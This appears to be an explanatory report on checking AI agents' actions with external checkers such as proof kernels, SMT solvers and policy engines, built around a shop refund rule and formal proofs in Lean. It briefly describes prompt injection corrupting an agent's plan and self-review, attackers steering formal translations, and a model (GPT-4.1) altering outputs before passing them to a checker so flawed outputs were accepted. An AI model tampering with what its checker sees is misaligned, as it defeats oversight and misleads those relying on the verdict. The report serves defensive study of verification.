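# Delegating the verification of AI agents' reasoning and actions to external checkers

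## Proposers, checkers and certificates

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next. It reads a request, calls a tool such as a search engine or a payment system, reads the result, and continues until the task is done. Language models make reasoning errors, and an email or web page that the agent reads can contain instructions that divert it from its task, an attack called prompt injection. One remedy is to have a separate program check what the agent has produced, and to let the agent proceed only if that program accepts it. Logicians, compiler writers and cryptographers each developed a version of this arrangement before language models existed, with their own names for the parts.

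The *proposer* is the system that produces a claim, a proof or an action; here it is usually an agent. The *checker* is a separate system that judges this output against a *specification*, a formal statement of what must hold. It returns a *verdict* of accept, reject or, if it runs out of time or cannot decide, unknown. The proposer often also sends a *certificate*, which is evidence that makes the claim easier to check than it was to find.

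Suppose a customer-service agent for an online shop wants to refund a $620 order that the customer bought 28 days ago. The shop allows refunds within 30 days, and above $500 a manager has to approve. Write d for the days since purchase, a for the amount in dollars, and m for "a manager has approved". The rule becomes

allow ⇔ d ≤ 30 ∧ (a ≤ 500 ∨ m)

where ⇔ means "exactly when", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". This formula is the specification, and the checker only has to put the values in:

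- Without approval: 28 ≤ 30 ∧ (620 ≤ 500 ∨ false) comes to true ∧ false, which is false. Reject.
- With approval: 28 ≤ 30 ∧ (620 ≤ 500 ∨ true) comes to true ∧ true, which is true. Accept.

The agent may have composed a moving paragraph about why this customer deserves the money. The formula has no variable for it.

The formula has no access to the shop's records either. If the order is really 45 days old but the agent reported 28 to the checker, the checker still accepts, and its verdict is correct for the values it received. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) calls this kind of result computational verification, which establishes that an output meets a stated specification, given the inputs. The paper does not attempt semantic verification, which would establish that the output is right about the outside world and would require a formal model of that world.

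### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

Finding two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes more work than checking a proposed pair. Someone who tries the primes in order fails 22 times, from 2 up to 79, before 83 divides it, but checking the pair 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. When the product has several hundred digits, a laptop can still multiply the two large primes almost instantly, but no publicly known method can recover them from the product on ordinary hardware in any useful time.

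The pair 83 and 97 is a certificate for the claim that 8,051 is not prime, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. It is valid even if it came from a lucky guess, a buggy program or a liar.

Two properties make this exact. Write L for the set of true claims and V(x, π) for the checker's answer to claim x with certificate π, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject. In the form that *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, gives them, the definitions are:

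- *Soundness*: if x is not in L, then V(x, π) = 0 for every π.
- *Completeness*: if x is in L, then V(x, π) = 1 for some π.

Neither soundness nor completeness is very useful alone, because a checker can be perfectly sound by rejecting everything or perfectly complete by accepting everything. Completeness here means *checker completeness*; this report covers the word's other meanings separately later.

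Nobody has to trust the proposer, because soundness holds "for every π", including certificates forged by a clever adversary. This makes soundness a property of the checker alone. Checker completeness guarantees only that a suitable certificate exists, so somebody still has to find it. The two properties come from the theory of interactive proofs, which Goldwasser and colleagues set out in 1989 and in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points to a recent version in machine learning, the self-proving models of Amit and colleagues. There, soundness has to hold against every possible prover, while the trained model's ability to convince the verifier is only an average over inputs. A weak proposer therefore leaves some of the user's work unfinished. An unsound checker is worse, because it can accept a certificate for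 a false claim, and the user may then act on that claim.

### Certifying algorithms and proof-carrying code

Al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra already described a partial check for a multiplication. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, start their history there and give the modern form: a certifying algorithm takes an input x and returns an output y together with a witness w, and a simple checker accepts the three only if w proves that y is the correct output for x. (Witness is their word for a certificate.)

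Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. Dividing both numbers by 6 confirms that it is a common divisor, but not that it is the greatest. An extended version of Euclid's algorithm also returns −1 and 3, which satisfy −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must divide the left-hand side, so it also divides 6 and cannot exceed it. The user can therefore verify the answer by checking two divisions and one sum, without looking at the program.

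Mehlhorn and Näher began to insist on such witnesses after a bug in their software library, LEDA. Since 1991 the library had included a test for whether a graph (a set of points with lines joining some of them) is planar, meaning that it can be drawn flat without crossing lines. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the test had classified as non-planar, along with a flat drawing of it. The well-known algorithm was correct, but its implementation contained a mistake that took them some days to find. They concluded that a program should return evidence for its answers. The new version returned an embedding for a planar graph and, for a non-planar one, a subgraph built on one of two small patterns that cannot be drawn flat. This version ran in quadratic time, whereas the old one had been linear, and a certifying test of equal speed took longer to develop.

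To check the planarity test's answer, the user needs to understand why the pattern on the screen rules out a flat drawing, but not the theorem that every non-planar graph contains one of those two patterns. An accepted witness shows only that this output is correct. The program may still be wrong on other inputs, so each output needs its own witness.

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied the same division of labour to code from strangers (the kernel in that title is the core of an operating system). Their certificates were formal proofs. A *formal proof* is an argument in a logical language in which every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so that a program can check it without any grasp of the subject. A year later Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, worked out the details, and the procedure runs like this:

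1. The code consumer, for example an operating system, publishes a safety policy: which operations a foreign program may perform, and under what conditions.
2. From the program and the policy, both sides compute a logical formula, the verification condition, whose truth guarantees that the program obeys the policy.
3. The code producer proves the formula and ships the proof with the program.
4. The consumer checks the proof once, loads the program, and runs it as often as it likes with no further run-time checks.

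The scheme depends on the consumer computing the formula in the second step, because a producer who could choose the formula would choose one that is easy to prove. Tampering is harmless because altering the code or the proof usually causes a rejection, and any altered program that still passes satisfies the policy. The consumer still has to trust the proof-checking program and the soundness of the policy.

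Producing the proofs was the weak point. Necula's examples were small, such as packet filters, which select the network messages an application receives. He doubted that the approach would scale to programs of realistic size, and placed more hope in compilers that generate a proof along with the code. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) revive the idea for AI agents in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, arguing that language models now remove much of the work of producing proofs. In their design, an agent attaches a proof to each tool call. A program named the Airlock derives the statement that needs proving, checks the proof, and executes the call only if the proof passes. If the agent finds no proof, the call does not run, and the task may fail.

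### What an acceptance guarantees

Not every checker in use around agents works from proofs, and the word "accepted" means something different for each kind.

| Checker | What it does | What an acceptance guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Proof kernel | Checks a finished formal proof, step by step | The statement follows from the stated axioms and definitions, in every case it covers |
| SMT solver | Searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints | Such values exist, or none exist, depending on the question |
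| Policy engine | Evaluates written rules on one request | This request satisfies the rules as written |
| Test suite | Runs a program on chosen inputs | The program behaved as expected on those inputs |
| Learned judge | Applies a trained model to the submission | Nothing in the logical sense; there is only the judge's track record |

A *proof assistant* is a program for writing formal proofs, and Lean is a prominent one. Its users can generate a proof with any automation they like because, as *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains, the automation has to output the proof in a minimal language, which Lean's small kernel then checks. A proof can therefore be verified without a human reading it. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026, which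 he had found with the company's model Claude and which ran to roughly 17 million lines of Lean code. That is too long for any human to read, but the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared "full confidence" in the result.

An *SMT solver* (satisfiability modulo theories) decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all hold at once. It searches for the answer itself, so it needs no certificate from the proposer, but it can run out of time on a hard question. The agent in *Sequent-Prover* (2026) writes constraints for the solver Z3, which gets 30 seconds and 256 megabytes of memory per call. A solver that stops at such a limit without an answer has not shown whether the constraints can all hold at once.

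The meaning of a solver's answer depends on whether the solver was asked to find a way to satisfy the rule or a way to violate it. In the refund example, suppose d = 28 and a = 620 are fixed but m is left open. If asked whether these values are consistent with the rule, the solver sets m to true and answers "satisfiable", although no manager has approved anything. If asked whether they are consistent with a violation of the rule, it also answers "satisfiable", this time with m set to false. Only when somebody supplies m = true does the solver find no possible violation, and that result justifies paying the refund.

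Existing systems use both forms of question. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) uses a solver to check whether the current state, the proposed action and the safety rules are consistent, which is enough as long as the state fixes every value the rules mention. *MANTRA* (2026), which builds tests of whether agents follow procedures, looks for conflicts. Its basic check combines one formal description of a procedure with the negation of another, so a satisfiable result gives a concrete sequence of steps on which the two disagree.

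Policy engines are simpler and fast. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells one for agents that uses rules written in a language named Cedar and denies any request that no rule permits. In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the English requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the Cedar rule beneath it requires an amount below 500. The engine enforces the rule, so a refund of exactly $500 fails even though the English requirement allows it. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a policy engine has to decide each request by itself, so its rules must be simple enough to decide on the spot, which limits what they can express. A proof checker has no such restriction, because the proposer has already done the deciding. Ciliberto and colleagues add that enforcing a policy on calls does not by itself show that the consequences of a permitted call are safe.

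Test suites are the checkers programmers know best, but passing one doesn't show that a program works on inputs nobody tried. McConnell and colleagues cite a version of Intel's Pentium chip that divided some numbers incorrectly because a lookup table was incomplete.

A learned judge is a language model or other trained model that reads a submission and passes or fails it. People use one because it can handle questions that no one knows how to formalise, but it can make the same kinds of mistake as the proposer. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes how a language-model verifier near the limit of its competence both rejects sound answers and misses flawed ones. This report discusses the evidence on how often judges err later.

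### Self-critique and handing over the task

Many agents review their own answers before giving them. This may well catch slips, but the reviewer has the same weights as the model that wrote the answer, and often starts from the same mistaken premise. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) makes the more general point that a verifier that certifies itself may contain an error that makes it wrongly certify its own correctness. The case for an external check is even stronger when someone is attacking the agent, because an injected instruction that corrupts the agent's plan can also corrupt its review. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that the model's plan cannot be trusted, so the model can't be responsible for enforcing its own limits.

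Delegating a whole task to another agent does not make anything easier to check. In an example from *PCM* (2026), one agent asks another to refund $120 on order 81, and the second agent has only the first agent's word for its claims. The remedy in *PCM* is to attach evidence in the form of entries from a log that the sending agent cannot write to, which the receiver verifies for itself. A signed record of the manager's approval would serve the same purpose in the refund example.

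In delegated checking, the agent does the work and sends an external checker only the part that the checker can judge. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, applied this to questions about code. An agent answered in prose, a language model translated the agent's claims into logical predicates, and formal tools tested whether the required conclusion followed from them. The tools validated the agent's reasoning on 13 of 20 errors involving uninitialised variables. On 20 questions about whether two programs were equivalent, the agent made 8 wrong judgments, and the tools caught 6 of them. Sistla and colleagues left checking the agent's claims against the code to future work, so a false claim could still pass if the conclusion followed from it.

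An agent that uses such a checker has a few formulas that the checker accepted and a good deal of reasoning that nothing has checked. How can it combine the two without contradicting itself? Besides the translation of "within 30 days" into d ≤ 30, which steps must it still take on trust? If its builders say that every step is checked, what would have to be true for the checking to be complete?

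## Whether the formal statement says what the agent meant

The shop's refund rule began as two English sentences, which somebody had to translate into the formula d ≤ 30 ∧ (a ≤ 500 ∨ m). The checker uses only the formula. If the formula allows refunds that the shop forbids, a sound checker will still accept them, each with a correct proof.

*Formalisation* is the translation of a claim or rule from ordinary language into a formal statement. A formalisation is *faithful* if the formal statement is true in exactly the situations in which the original, as its author meant it, is true. Faithfulness is easily confused with two properties that software can test. A statement is *syntactically valid* if it obeys the grammar and typing rules of the formal language; "d ≤ ∧ 30" does not, and a compiler will reject it. A statement is *provable* if it follows from the assumptions in force. The formula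 a ≤ 500 ∨ a > 500 is syntactically valid and provable, but it is useless as a refund rule because it allows every refund. Conversely, the false claim "a manager approved every refund last year" may be formalised faithfully but have no proof.

Faithfulness is harder to test, since one side of the comparison is what a person had in mind.

### Three wrong refund rules

Suppose someone types the rule into a program without brackets, as d ≤ 30 ∧ a ≤ 500 ∨ m. Most programming languages apply "and" before "or", so the rule becomes

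allow ⇔ (d ≤ 30 ∧ a ≤ 500) ∨ m

A manager has approved a $620 order from 45 days ago. The right-hand side comes to (false ∧ false) ∨ true, which is true, so the checker accepts. The intended rule rejects this order because 45 is more than 30. The shop wanted a manager's approval to lift only the price limit, but under this formula it also lifts the time limit. The two formulas give different results only for approved orders older than 30 days, so the mistake could go unnoticed for months.

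The next error is about the calendar. "Within 30 days" has to count from something, and the shop counts from purchase. A translator who counts from delivery, and writes e for the days since then, gets

allow ⇔ e ≤ 30 ∧ (a ≤ 500 ∨ m)

A customer bought a $620 item 35 days ago, received it six days later, and has a manager's approval. Counted from delivery, the formula becomes 29 ≤ 30 ∧ (false ∨ true), so the checker accepts the refund. Counted from purchase, 35 ≤ 30 is false and the refund should fail. The error is harder to spot if the translator keeps the letter d but describes it as "days since the customer got the order". The formula is then identical to the correct one, and the only error is in the variable's description, which the solver never uses. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), a guide for AWS customers, calls such descriptions "the single most important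 factor in accuracy".

Finally, suppose that another page of the shop's terms excludes clearance items. Write c for "this is a clearance item", → for "if ... then" and ¬ for "not". There are now two rules:

allow ⇔ d ≤ 30 ∧ (a ≤ 500 ∨ m)

c → ¬allow

A customer returns a clearance item with d = 28, a = 620 and a manager's approval. The first rule makes "allow" true and the second makes it false, so no assignment of values satisfies both rules and the facts. As before, the solver tests a conclusion by looking for a way to violate it:

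- Rules ∧ facts ∧ ¬allow: unsatisfiable, so "allow" follows.
- Rules ∧ facts ∧ allow: unsatisfiable, so "do not allow" follows too.
- Rules ∧ facts ∧ ¬(the shop owes this customer a million dollars): unsatisfiable, so the shop owes the customer a million dollars.

The solver is right every time. A conclusion follows from some premises if no situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false, and here no situation makes all the premises true. Logicians call such a proof *vacuous*. An agent that asks only the first question will get a yes and make the payment.

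Real policies contain conflicting rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, 2025) describes an airline's refund policy that first denies refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, and later grants them to passengers whom the airline refused to let board. A human reader takes the later passage as an exception. The automatic translation produced two separate rules without making the second an exception to the first, so a passenger with a valid ticket who is refused boarding for lack of a seat is both denied and granted a refund.

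### Remedies and what they miss

Contradictory premises are the easiest of the three errors to catch, because a solver can look for them directly. *Sequent-Prover* counts a claim as proved only if the premises are consistent and adding the negated claim makes them inconsistent. The check has to include the facts of the case. The shop's two rules are consistent on their own, since most items aren't clearance items, so someone who tests only the rules will miss the conflict.

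A premise that the translator has made up, like the misplaced bracket and the wrong starting date, does not make the premises inconsistent. In one example in *Sequent-Prover*, the premises establish that an animal named Rockie is a rabbit or a squirrel, and the question is whether Rockie is a turtle. The expected answer is "uncertain", because no premise rules out a rabbit or squirrel that is also a turtle. A small model without the paper's special training added two premises, that rabbits are not turtles and that squirrels are not turtles. The solver then concluded that Rockie is not a turtle, and the model answered "false". Both additions are true of real animals, which makes them hard to notice, but the task was to determine what follows from the given premises.

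Another remedy is to translate the formula back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original rule. The rule with the misplaced bracket comes back as "allow the refund if the order is at most 30 days old and costs at most $500, or if a manager has approved it". Anyone who works at the shop would spot the problem. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) automate this comparison in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. A language model formalises a rule, translates the formula back into English, and formalises that English again. A solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent.

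This test works less well on the bracket. The English sentence above accurately describes the wrong formula, so a competent translator will turn it back into the same wrong formula, and the solver will find the two equivalent. The better the later translations are, the more reliably an error in the first one goes undetected. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that a rule passes if the first translation drops a condition and the last one reproduces the omission. The test can catch rules that are difficult enough for the model to make different mistakes on different attempts.

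They ran it on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. On the first pass the two formulas agreed for 45% to 66% of the rules, depending on the model and the body of law. Up to three rounds of repair, guided by a model's diagnosis of the faulty step, raised this to between 78% and 86%. A separate, much smaller language model then compared each original rule with its back-translation. Across all the repair methods they tried, it judged the back-translation to be unrelated to the original or in contradiction with it for about 16% of the rules that had passed and 28% of those that had failed. Passing is therefore some evidence of faithfulness, but not much. The small model is unreliable on legal text, so the 16% is a rough figure. No repair method worked for twenty-six of the rules, for the same kinds of reasons as in the refund example: nested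 "and" and "or", exceptions, number limits that depend on something else, and concepts for which the vocabulary had no symbol.

### Comparing several translations

An alternative to back-translation is to have several models translate the same text into logic and use a solver to compare the results. For two versions of the refund rule, F and G, the solver looks for values that make one true and the other false. If F is the correct rule and G has the misplaced bracket, the solver might return d = 31, a = 620, m = true. This is useful even to people who can't read logic, because someone can ask the shop's owner whether they would refund an approved order after 31 days.

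AWS sells a service built on this idea, called Automated Reasoning checks (ARc). It translates a policy document into rules once. When a chatbot then answers a customer's question, three language models each translate the question and answer into premises and a claim. Unless all three translations agree, ARc reports an ambiguity instead of giving a verdict. An and colleagues tested ARc three times on each of 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, without anyone correcting the translated policies beforehand. Of the 1,689 resulting decisions, 558 were on answers that ARc should not approve.

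| Method | Wrong approvals (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Share of approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations that must agree | 10 (1.8%) | 169 (14.9%) | 94.4% |
| ARc, one translation | 27 (4.8%) | 317 (28.0%) | 92.2% |
| Three language-model judges that must agree | 30 (5.4%) | 366 (32.4%) | 92.4% |

Requiring agreement cut wrong approvals by almost two thirds, but it also cut right ones by almost half, so an approval became only slightly more trustworthy. With agreement required, 85% of the correct answers were not approved. The published results put these in a single column that combines answers ARc could not decide with answers it rejected, so they don't show what share was undecided.

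An and colleagues report a headline result of "99.4% soundness", meaning that 99.4% of all decisions were not wrong approvals. This is different from soundness in logic. They note that the measure rewards abstention and has to be considered together with the share of correct answers approved. Buliani and colleagues are less careful, and tell customers that ARc was right over 99% of the time when it marked an answer as valid, although the figure from the paper's counts is 94.4%.

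Low approval is tolerable for a chatbot that can try again or pass the customer to a person. When a language model used ARc's feedback to revise its answers on policies from six businesses, the share of its answers that ARc approved rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. Because ARc itself did the approving, this shows that the model got better at producing answers ARc accepts, and only indirectly that the answers were correct.

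Agreement between translators also doesn't prove that a formula is correct. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they can share a misreading. If all three take "within 30 days" to mean days since delivery, the solver will find their formulas equivalent even if the agent meant something else. When every translator has to use the same list of variables, two of them can also understand a variable differently and still write the same formula. Disagreement is more informative, and sometimes it is caused by ambiguity in the text. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies repeated formalisation to requirements for medical devices, where there is usually no correct formal version to compare with, and finds that it exposes hidden ambiguity in the requirements. Somebody then has to decide what the sentence means, because a majority vote among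 translators would hide the ambiguity without resolving it.

### Tests and human readers

A person who knows the rule can also test the formal statement on cases with known answers. The refund rule has three conditions (in time, at most $500, approved), and the version with the misplaced bracket gives the right verdict on six of the eight possible combinations. The two failures are late orders with a manager's approval, which a tester tends to leave out because no manager would approve one.

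Whether a test catches the delivery error depends on how the tester writes it. A test that supplies "d = 28" directly can't reveal the error, because the tester has already counted the days. A test that starts from the order record (bought on 1 March, delivered on 7 March, return requested on 5 April) does expose it. ARc can use a solver to generate test cases from the translated policy, each with the verdict that the translated policy gives, so the person only has to judge whether that verdict is correct.

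The last resort is for a person to read the formal statement. The reader can ignore the proof, but people are not very good at this either. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) had people review changes to the rules that control access to cloud systems. On the hardest part of the task, reviewers were right 39% of the time without a readable summary of which requests the policy would allow, and 93% of the time with one. A language model produced the summaries by simplifying the results of a formal analysis of the policy. According to Vatsa and colleagues, language models working alone explained policies fluently but could not reason reliably about their exact meaning. A reviewer who relies on a chatbot's explanation of a formula may therefore approve a formula that means something else.

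An and colleagues measured how much careful review helps, using the airline's refund policy and 62 test questions. Before review, ARc approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 that it should not have approved. After several person-hours of corrections, it approved 20 of the 44 and none of the 18. This is encouraging, but with only 18 such answers, the true error rate could still be around 15%, and only about a third of the questions had been withheld from the reviewers. Some of the work involved ambiguity in the policy itself. The policy offers a refund for a delay of five hours or more but doesn't make clear whether a passenger who flew anyway can claim it, and only the airline can settle that.

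Mathematicians have the same problem with theorems. In December 2025, in a discussion among Lean users titled *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute proposed that a trusted person should write the target theorem in advance, in a file with the proof left blank. A tool then checks that a submitted proof proves that theorem and not an altered version. Rute adds that the target itself could be wrong, and that a proof can look convincing because someone has put inconsistent assumptions before the theorem, which is the same problem as with the clearance item. Timothy Chow replied that famous conjectures are the easier case. Many people have scrutinised Lean's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, for example, but an average referee would struggle to confirm that a lemma in a preprint matches its Lean version.

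These remedies all examine the specification, but an agent can also corrupt the input. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) describes a system that turns a user's instructions into constraints and checks whether a model's output obeys them. The system wrongly accepted 23 outputs. In all 23 cases, GPT-4.1, which ran the check, had altered the output while passing it to the checker, so the checker judged the altered text. Only one of the 18 wrong rejections came from a constraint that was not in the instructions. Using ordinary code to copy the outputs would prevent the alterations.

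### Right answers with empty proofs

A benchmark that scores only final answers can't detect any of this, because a model may work out the answer on its own and call the solver without relying on the result. *Sequent-Prover* therefore scores the programs separately from the answers. An attempt counts as "verified-correct" if the answer is right, the solver returned a real verdict, at least one program mentioned a quarter or more of the significant words in the problem, and at least one program was not trivial (an example of a trivial program is one that only asserts "true").

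The two scores can differ widely. On 33 shared benchmarks, the paper's 9-billion-parameter model was about one percentage point less accurate than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, but its verified-correct rate was 35 points higher. By this measure, many of the larger model's correct answers were not supported by its solver programs. The comparison favours the smaller model somewhat, because its training examples had to pass the same word-counting test.

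Word counting is also a poor measure of meaning. The correct refund formula and the one with the misplaced bracket contain exactly the same symbols, so they would get the same score. *Sequent-Prover* concedes that no automatic check can certify that a translation has preserved the meaning. Most tasks have no correct formula to compare against. Even when there is one, no algorithm can decide in every case whether two formulas of first-order logic (the logic of "for all" and "there exists") are equivalent.

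### Does formalising only move the error?

A sceptic could object that formal checking moves the agent's mistakes from its reasoning to its translation of claims into formal statements. The standard reply is that a statement is much shorter than its proof, so there is less to get wrong, and that people can check a statement once and reuse it many times.

An example from An and colleagues shows the reply at its strongest. A park charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount comes with a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the price in credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. Tax adds 10%. Can a senior with $35.40 get in?

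- Without credits: 37.50 × 0.60 + 10 = 32.50, and tax makes it $35.75, which is too much.
- With $15 of credits: 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = 38.125. The credits cost $9 and the remaining $23.125 is cash, so the visitor spends $32.125, and tax makes it $35.34.

So the senior can get in by accepting the smaller discount. Two Claude models from 2025 wrongly judged the answer "no, $35.40 is not enough" to be correct. To check that answer, the translators had to translate only three facts (senior, low season, $35.40) and one claim. The solver then did the search that the models had failed to do.

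The reply is much weaker for the refund rule, because once d, a and m have values, almost no reasoning is left. Nearly all the work is in translating correctly. The formula still protects the shop from a customer's emotional appeal, but it prevents few logical errors by the agent.

Checking the statement by reading it also fails when the statement is long. ARc turned a 274-page document into 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules, too many for anyone to review in an afternoon. A theorem that looks short in Lean can depend on pages of definitions, all of which the reader must also check. In the discussion that Rute started, Joseph Myers pointed out that stating the problems in one collection of open problems took over 4,000 lines of supporting Lean files beyond the main mathematical library.

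Reuse fails if every request needs a new translation. ARc reuses the policy but translates each answer separately, and its results in the table above give the sceptic some support. With one translation per answer, ARc did about as well as three language-model judges that used no formal logic. The comparison is a little unfair to ARc, because no person had corrected the policies and because a solver returns a counterexample that people can inspect, rather than a judge's opinion. But the results give little support to the claim that translation errors are rarer than reasoning errors when a machine does all of the translating.

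Fresh translation is even riskier when there is an attacker. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a gate for financial agents in which a model translates a firm's policies into Lean and revises the translation until it compiles. The translation can compile and still misstate a policy. Rashie names the translation step as the system's main weak point, because an attacker who can influence the text may get the model to write valid Lean code with the wrong meaning.

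The shop can avoid most of this. Its rule is one line long and applies to every refund, and the purchase date, the price and the manager's approval can come straight from the order system, so no language model has to translate anything while a customer is waiting. Someone who knows the policy still has to read the rule and the description of d.

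## Why a proof checker can be trusted

Suppose someone has confirmed that the formal statement matches what the agent meant, and the checker accepts the agent's proof. The statement could still be false, because the checker is a program and may have bugs.

The *trusted base* of a verdict is everything that has to be right for the verdict to mean what it should. For a formal proof, this includes the checking program, the logic whose rules it applies, the compiler that translated the program into machine code, and the computer it runs on. A fault anywhere else may waste the user's time, but it can't make the checker accept a false statement.

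A proof assistant meets the *de Bruijn criterion* if it produces complete proofs that a separate program can check, and if that program is small enough for a sceptic to inspect or rewrite. Lean, with its small kernel, follows this design rule. Later researchers named the rule after N. G. de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who began work in the late 1960s on Automath, one of the earliest systems for checking proofs by computer.

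### From a proof script to the kernel

Write p for "the order is recent enough" and q for "a manager has approved". The theorem p ∧ q → q ∧ p is about as dull as a theorem can be, but Lean handles it in the same way as a hard one:

1. A person or an agent writes a *proof script*, which is a list of instructions called tactics. Here they might be "assume the left-hand side", "split the goal into two halves" and "take each half from the assumption". A single command that tells Lean to search for a proof would also do.
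2. A large part of Lean called the elaborator runs the instructions and fills in whatever the script left out. The result is a *proof term*, a complete proof in Lean's minimal language. In this case it is `fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩`, which means "given a proof h of the left-hand side, pair its right half with its left half".
3. The *kernel* works out what the term proves. Since h proves p ∧ q, its right half proves q and its left half proves p, so the pair proves q ∧ p. This matches the theorem, and the kernel accepts.

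If a faulty tactic puts the halves in the wrong order, the term becomes `fun h => ⟨h.left, h.right⟩`. The kernel computes that this term proves p ∧ q → p ∧ q, which isn't the theorem, and rejects it. Errors in the tactic, or in the language model's script, therefore don't make the kernel accept a wrong proof.

The elaborator also translates the theorem's *statement* from the user's text into the kernel's language, and its mistakes there do matter. If it groups "and" and "or" differently from the reader, the kernel will check a valid proof of a statement that nobody intended. A reader who looks only at the source text therefore still relies on the elaborator.

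The tactics in a proof script are programs that run in the same process as the kernel, so a malicious tactic could tamper with the kernel's memory. Lean's release notes describe this as a known danger. The remedy is to write the finished proof terms to a file and check them in a separate process that doesn't run the scripts.

### Answers with and without a proof

An SMT solver such as Z3 usually returns an answer without a proof. If the answer is "satisfiable", the solver can also return values, and anyone can check the answer by substituting them into the constraints. "Unsatisfiable" means that no such values exist, so there is nothing to substitute. In the refund example, "unsatisfiable" justified the payment because the solver had found no way to violate the rule. Without a proof, everything the solver did to reach that answer belongs to the trusted base.

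Consider three refunds and two managers. Every refund needs a manager, and no manager may handle more than one. Write x₁₂ = 1 if refund 1 goes to manager 2 and x₁₂ = 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for the other pairs. The rules become five inequalities:

- x₁₁ + x₁₂ ≥ 1, x₂₁ + x₂₂ ≥ 1 and x₃₁ + x₃₂ ≥ 1 (every refund has a manager)
- x₁₁ + x₂₁ + x₃₁ ≤ 1 and x₁₂ + x₂₂ + x₃₂ ≤ 1 (no manager has two)

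A solver could try all 64 combinations of zeros and ones and report that none works. It could also return a certificate with the instruction to add up each line. The first line then shows that the sum of all six variables is at least 3, and the second shows that it is at most 2. A reader can check this contradiction without knowing how the solver found it.

*PBLean* (Szeider, 2026) presents a checker for certificates of this kind, written in Lean and proved sound in Lean. An accepted certificate becomes a Lean theorem, which the user can build into a larger proof. The method can handle certificates with tens of thousands of steps, which would exhaust the computer's memory if Lean had to write out every step as a proof term. However, the checker runs as compiled code, so users must also trust Lean's compiler.

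An answer without a proof is good enough for some purposes. According to slides from Lean (2026), Z3 helped Microsoft catch thousands of defects in its software. Programmers can usually confirm a reported defect by running the program, so a wrong report wastes little of their time. Z3 worked less well for verifying whole programs, because small changes to the code could make a previously successful proof fail. Leonardo de Moura, who created Z3, started the Lean project in 2013.

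### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

The zeta function takes a complex number (a number a + bi, where i² = −1) and returns another. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, it equals zero only at numbers whose real part, a, is ½. The conjecture matters because the zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed.

Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026. Its 17 million lines of Lean are divided into 175,187 files called modules. In a note that Mint (2026) quotes, he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

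Eight days earlier, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) had explained how to interpret such claims and warned that AI-generated Lean code needs some tests before anyone relies on it. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* attributes the post to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard and lists its four questions: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

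Andrew Sutherland of MIT used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to run a long series of checks, and published a running log. Most of the details below come from the version of 22:05 UTC on 20 November, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

The statement came from Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. It asserts that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it an artificial one there. The condition s ≠ 1 excludes that value. The statement was already public when Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so Alpöge was working on a statement that other people had written.

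All the modules compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC. This was necessary, but it doesn't show that the proofs are complete, because Lean gives only a warning when someone has left a proof blank.

An audit of the axioms rules out blanks. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and Lean can list every axiom on which a theorem depends, however indirectly. A blank proof appears on the list as a special extra axiom. So would a line in which the author had simply assumed the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps ten million lines earlier. For Alpöge's five main theorems, the list contained only Lean's three standard axioms:

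- *Propositional extensionality* treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
- *Choice* lets a proof pick an element from any collection that is known not to be empty.
- *Quotient soundness* lets a proof group related objects and treat the group as one object, as when ½, 2/4 and 3/6 become a single number.

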